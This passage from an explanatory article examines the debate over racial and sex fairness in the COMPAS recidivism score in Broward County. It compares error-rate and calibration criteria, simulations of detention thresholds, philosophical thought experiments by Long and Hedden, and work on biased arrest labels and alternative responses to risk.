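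The same criticism applies to Northpointe's defense. Positive predictive value also depends on how far above the threshold people are, so a single threshold will generally produce unequal predictive values. Corbett-Davies and Goel rejected both measures as tests of fairness, whereas the *Post* article had treated equal rearrest rates within each risk category as something a fair score should have.

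### The estimated cost of equal error rates

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that if false positive rates must be equal, the best policy is to use a different threshold for each race. They also estimated the drawbacks of such a policy in Broward County. They trained their own model on 3,377 defendants to predict a violent arrest within two years, without using race, and assumed that the county would detain the riskiest 30 percent. With one threshold for everyone, among defendants who had no violent arrest, the county would have detained 32 percent of those who were black and 14 percent of those who were white.

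Equalizing those rates while detaining the same number of people would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent. About 14 percent of the people detained would have been low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Requiring equal detention rates for both races would have increased violent crime by an estimated 9 percent.

These estimates come from a simulated county that follows the model exactly, which Broward did not. "Crime" here means arrests, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the cost in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, arguing that rearrest records are biased. The sample also seems to share ProPublica's sampling error, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues required two full years of follow-up only for people without a violent arrest.

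In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel expressed the trade-off as risk thresholds for detention. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the right threshold is a 25 percent risk. Equalizing false positive rates would require a threshold of 17 percent for one group and 31 percent for the other.

White defendants would face the lower, stricter threshold, because the county would have to detain more of them to make the rates match. (The paper prints the two figures the other way round, but its discussion describes the threshold for white defendants as the stricter one.) Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that both groups would lose, because the county would jail white defendants whose risk did not justify it and release black defendants who were more dangerous, whose victims would mostly be people in their own communities.

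That conclusion assumes that a day in jail does the same harm to every defendant and community. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledged that detention might do more harm to black defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for them. That policy would be open to legal challenge, because US courts apply their strictest review to government decisions that classify people by race. A 2019 Idaho bill would nonetheless have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates, but it did not pass.

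### Why calibration does not clear COMPAS

In the *Post* article, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that the COMPAS score might still be biased and that nobody could fully check while Northpointe kept its formula secret. They also warned that arrests may be a skewed measure of crime.

A year later they showed how a calibrated score can discriminate. In an example from the 2017 paper, 20 percent of black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30 percent. The score's designer uses criminal records to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20 percent. The score is calibrated because, in both groups, 20 percent of the people with a score of 20 percent reoffend. Yet the court detains the riskiest black defendants and no white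 defendants, however high their actual risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel compared leaving out predictive information to redlining, in which banks denied loans to creditworthy black applicants by judging them on their neighborhood alone. Nobody has found evidence that Northpointe left out information on purpose, but a designer can do so by accident. The 2017 model predicted violent arrests slightly better than COMPAS (an AUC of 0.75 versus 0.73), so COMPAS did not make the best use of the available information. The calibration results from Flores and colleagues therefore cannot rule out this kind of discrimination.

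COMPAS fails the calibration test for sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 55 percent of women in Broward County with a score of 7 were arrested again, compared with about 65 percent of men with the same score. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to be arrested again as a man with a 5. By the standard that Flores and colleagues applied to race, the score has a predictive bias against women.

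The statisticians thought the racial gap called for a response even if it was unavoidable. In the *Post*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that the errors fall disproportionately on black defendants, creating "an obligation to explore alternative policies." They suggested that courts might end money bail and use measures such as electronic monitoring, so that a wrong rating would no longer put anyone in jail. In 2017 they added that courts could collect better data to reduce errors, or raise the detention threshold for everyone to reduce wrongful detentions in every group.

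## Whether false positive rates are the right test of fairness

The impossibility results do not show whether fairness requires equal predictive values or equal error rates. In December 2016 ProPublica cited those results in support of its story, reporting that the bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design." It attributed the gap in error rates to Northpointe's decision to aim for equal predictive values, whereas the statisticians had attributed it to unequal rearrest rates.

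### The case for equal error rates

Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist in Chicago, told ProPublica that equal predictive value amounts to "optimal discrimination." Equal predictive value conflicts with equal error rates only because prediction is uncertain, and it leaves one group "paying the price for the uncertainty." In October 2016 Srebro, Moritz Hardt and Eric Price had proposed equal error rates as a definition of nondiscrimination. They argued that this definition shifts the burden of poor predictions to the decision maker, who can do something about them.

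Using the Broward data, Alexandra Chouldechova changed how the scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The share of higher-risk ratings that proved correct stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for black defendants. ProPublica took this as a sign that a revised formula could wrongly flag fewer black defendants without losing its ability to predict.

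That is too optimistic. The 69 percent figure covers only people rated higher risk, and a stricter cutoff usually raises it by leaving out the doubtful cases. If the false positive rate for black defendants fell to the white rate of 23 percent and the predictive value were 69 percent, about half of the black defendants who were later rearrested would have had a low rating, up from 28 percent. The share of all black defendants rated correctly would fall slightly. Chouldechova herself said that equal outcomes would mean having to "treat people differently."

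Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, made a more careful case for using error rates to assess fairness in a 2020 article, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argued that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, whereas fairness mostly concerns what the judge does to that person. Any rule for acting on a score trades wrongful detentions against wrongful releases. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between two groups, the rule may give less weight to the interests of one of them. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants (805 to 532) and about 0.8 among white defendants (349 to 461).

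Hellman treated an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself. Because of infra-marginality, a single threshold can produce unequal ratios even when the court gives everyone's interests the same weight. She also argued that better predictions would reduce the problem, and that the law allows more ways to improve them than designers assume. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report her view that using race to decide which other facts a tool should consider is not necessarily unlawful discrimination.

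ProPublica's reporters claimed more than Hellman did. In an August 2016 exchange with Abe Gong, Jeff Larson pointed to the higher false positive rate and concluded that the score "over predicts" black defendants' risk. Gong replied that unequal false positives are neither necessary nor sufficient for statistical bias, meaning a systematic difference between predictions and outcomes. Larson correctly pointed out that Gong had compared the violence score with arrests for any crime. But fixing the mistake strengthened Gong's point, because his plot of outcomes at each score "tightens up quite a bit" with the right score. Larson's conclusion does not follow from the false positive rates, and ProPublica's own counts contradict it, since black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in both risk bands.

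### Long's grading example and Hedden's coins

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argued that unequal false positive rates are not unfair, though they may be a symptom of something that is. He imagined a teacher grading papers from two class sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80 percent of the B grades the teacher gives are correct.

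| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| A papers wrongly given a B | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote a paper that deserved an A but got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely as an A student in section 1 to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because the same teacher would have graded him the same way in section 1. If the teacher graded section 1 a little more harshly, so that only 75 percent of its Bs were right, Filbert should prefer section 2, even though the false positive rate would still be much higher there (40 percent, against 15 percent in section 1).

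Long generalizes from this, arguing that a higher false positive rate gives people no reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, in Long's view, they have no complaint that the procedure is unfair to their group, and if nobody has that complaint, the rate alone does not make the procedure unfair.

A defender of error rates should reject the claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1. The teacher misjudged 40 percent of the A papers in section 2 and 10 percent in section 1. If one rubric applies to every paper, the A papers in section 2 must have looked more like B papers. If they really were closer to the line between A and B, Long is right. But the rubric may be bad at recognizing the kind of good work that section 2 students write. In that case, Filbert has a complaint about how the teacher treats his section, and the 80 percent figure would not reveal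 it.

The same could happen in a court if the questionnaire made law-abiding black defendants look riskier than law-abiding white ones. The AUCs for the two groups are similar, which is evidence against a large difference of this kind in Broward, at least when the outcome measured is rearrest.

Long also imagines a county that uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for black defendants, so some of them would be denied money that white defendants at the same risk received. He thinks the criterion appeals to people in the bail case because it happens to favor the disadvantaged group there.

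Like Corbett-Davies and Goel, Long would accept a higher threshold for detaining black defendants if jail does them more harm, for example because wrongful detentions do more damage to a neighborhood as they accumulate. That harm can differ between groups whether or not their base rates differ.

In 2021 another philosopher, Brian Hedden, extended the criticism to most of the other statistical criteria. In his example, each person holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and the people are divided between two rooms. A predictor uses the labeled chance as the score and forecasts heads if it is above one half. The room plays no part in the forecast, and no predictor could do better. Suppose room A has twelve coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and eight with a 12.5 percent chance, while room B has ten coins with a 60 percent chance and ten with a 40 percent chance.

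| Expected results | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The two rooms have the same base rate, but their error rates and predictive values differ. Hedden concluded that fairness cannot require equal error rates or equal predictive values. He ruled out every criterion he examined except calibration within each group.

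The example refutes the view that unequal error rates are always unfair. It is a much weaker objection to Hellman's view that they are a reason to look further, because the label on each coin gives its true chance of heads and leaves nothing else to find out. COMPAS, by contrast, uses partial information about people, and that information may be worse for one group than for the other.

### Whether rearrest measures reoffending

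Both sides in the Broward dispute count arrests, although courts want to know about crimes. A defendant counted as a "false positive" may have committed a crime that the police never discovered, and a rearrested defendant may be innocent. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how much such errors could matter. They supposed that black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate, and that the records differed because more of the white reoffenders escaped arrest. They assumed no false arrests and complete records for black defendants to keep the mathematics simple.

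In ProPublica's counts, this would mean that about 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended. The effect on the error rates depends on how COMPAS had rated those 296 people. The table shows three possibilities, calculated from ProPublica's counts. In the middle one, COMPAS rated them higher risk as often as it did the white defendants who were rearrested, 52 percent of the time.

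| | Black, as recorded | White, as recorded | White, hidden reoffenders all rated low | White, 52% rated higher risk | White, all rated higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 29% | 16% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% | 47% | 38% | 29% |

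Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between the two ratings, the disparities are larger than those ProPublica reported. The gap in false positive rates shrinks only if COMPAS rated fewer than about 23 percent of these reoffenders higher risk, and the gap in false negative rates shrinks only if it rated more than about 52 percent of them higher risk. The two gaps therefore cannot both shrink, and between those percentages both grow.

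This weakens the statisticians' explanation, because the error rates differ even though the offending rates are equal. The scenario also undermines the defense based on calibration. In the middle case, 77 percent of the white defendants rated higher risk would have reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the black defendants, so the rating would overstate black defendants' risk, as Larson said it did. Yet COMPAS would look just as well calibrated, because the arrest records would be the same ones that Flores and colleagues analyzed, and checking scores against arrests cannot show whether the arrests are skewed.

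Equal offending is an assumption, however, because nobody has measured the true rates in Broward. Fogliato and colleagues note that the limited evidence does not suggest that unequal policing is a major factor in arrests for violent crime. Evidence of unequal policing is stronger for minor offenses, which make up most arrests. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, but black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the data do not show more violent offending by black people either. One figure they cite is that black people made up 39 percent of those convicted of violent felonies in state courts in 2006. That hardly supports their argument, because it is about three times black people's share of the population, although convictions may be biased too.

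Long accepts that arrests may be a poor measure of crime. If judges read a COMPAS score as the risk of a new crime, and police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the score is miscalibrated for the judges' purpose, which Long considers unfair. He would correct the risk estimates, not equalize false positive rates, because the size of the adjustment needed to equalize them depends on the difference in recorded base rates, whatever its cause.

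In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) studied how soon 8,690 Broward defendants were rearrested, following each from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. They found no significant racial difference among defendants rated medium or high risk. Among those rated low risk, black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often than white defendants, and the gap became statistically detectable after about nine months. With other recorded characteristics held constant, black defendants' rearrest rate in this group was 1.25 times that of white defendants.

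Han and colleagues found the gap even when they compared people with identical scores, so it does not come from black defendants having more 3s and 4s within the low band. It could mean that COMPAS understates black defendants' risk or that police watch them more closely, as could the gap in violent arrests that Flores and colleagues found. Han and colleagues suggest that possible causes include differences in enforcement and unequal access to housing, jobs and support, but they cannot separate these causes with their data.

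### The 12 to 19 percent estimate

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim to have found racial bias in COMPAS with methods that avoid the earlier criticisms. By reweighting or matching people with similar characteristics, they estimate that black people received COMPAS scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people of other races. This is a difference in scores, although they later describe the same range as a gap in recidivism rates.

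The estimate does not isolate the effect of race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix include sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, and no prior arrests or charges. Some of the difference may therefore come from criminal records, which COMPAS uses openly. The data also pool three separate scores, including one for the risk of missing court.

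They also report that a standard AI model amplifies the bias in the data by about 21 percent. They trained the model on COMPAS's own ratings, and its predictions differed more by race than the ratings did. This shows what can happen when one model imitates another, but it does not show that COMPAS exaggerated a bias in arrest records.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not rebut the critics on calibration. They accept that COMPAS "is not biased as a measure of rearrest," but object to using rearrest as the standard. They argue that if arrests overstate black defendants' offending, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime just as well, so the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy may not exist.

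The argument is logically sound, but their own experiment shows how much it would have to explain. They built a model to predict rearrest, then adjusted it to narrow the gap in error rates between black and other defendants.

| | Black, before | Black, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested but rated high risk | 27% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Rearrested but rated low risk | 24% | 51% | 50% | 72% |

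The adjustment spared many people a wrong high-risk label and narrowed the racial gap in those labels from 17 percentage points to 5, largely by rating far fewer people high risk. Bias in arrests of black defendants cannot explain why the adjusted model also missed many more of the other defendants who were rearrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that the adjustment could overcorrect for bias in arrests, and they cannot show whether it does without data on actual offending.

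### Combining the measures or changing the response to risk

If both kinds of equality matter, a court could try to weigh them against each other. In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) argues that the right way to do this is to take a weighted sum of the values of all the measures of accuracy and fairness. He derives this from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The main assumption is that a person should be indifferent between two gambles that are equally good by every measure the person cares about.

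Kinney leaves the weights given to accuracy and equal errors to moral and political debate, and his COMPAS example shows how much the results depend on such choices. He used two measures of accuracy and one of the racial gap in errors. With his first formula for converting these measures into values, COMPAS did best when all the weight went to equal errors, which is surprising because ProPublica had criticized COMPAS for unequal errors. When he used a formula that penalized the racial gap more heavily, COMPAS did best when all the weight went to one of the accuracy measures.

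Kinney's accuracy figures also treat a COMPAS score of 7 as a 70 percent chance of rearrest, though about 60 percent of people with that score were rearrested. He warns against reading much into the total for a single algorithm, since the method is meant for comparing alternatives. The method cannot settle the dispute between Srebro and Long, because Long would give equal false positive rates a weight of zero.

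In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson doubts that any choice of metric will solve the problem. She compares all prediction to a mirror because it projects past patterns into the future. If police arrested black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will assign them higher risk. She argues that adjusting the forecasts to equalize results distorts them without changing the underlying inequality. Returning to judges' intuition doesn't solve the problem either, because judges also predict from an unequal past, and do so less precisely.

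Mayson would first ask what courts need to predict. If the concern is serious crime and no data measure it fairly, courts have no basis for predicting it, and she does not accept "any arrest" as a substitute just because it is easier to count. Her position would rule out the general score at the center of the Broward dispute. Where the data are good enough, she would have courts respond to a high score with support instead of detention wherever possible, so that a false positive would be someone who got help they did not need.

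Her proposal would make the errors less harmful without making the error rates equal. It also puts the burden on the courts that act on the scores, whichever method produced them. Megan Stevenson, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, does not treat unequal false positive rates as a measure of racial bias, but she sees plenty of reasons to worry about them. She thinks that worry "calls into question the entire regime of using risk" to restrict people's liberty, including when judges estimate the risk themselves.
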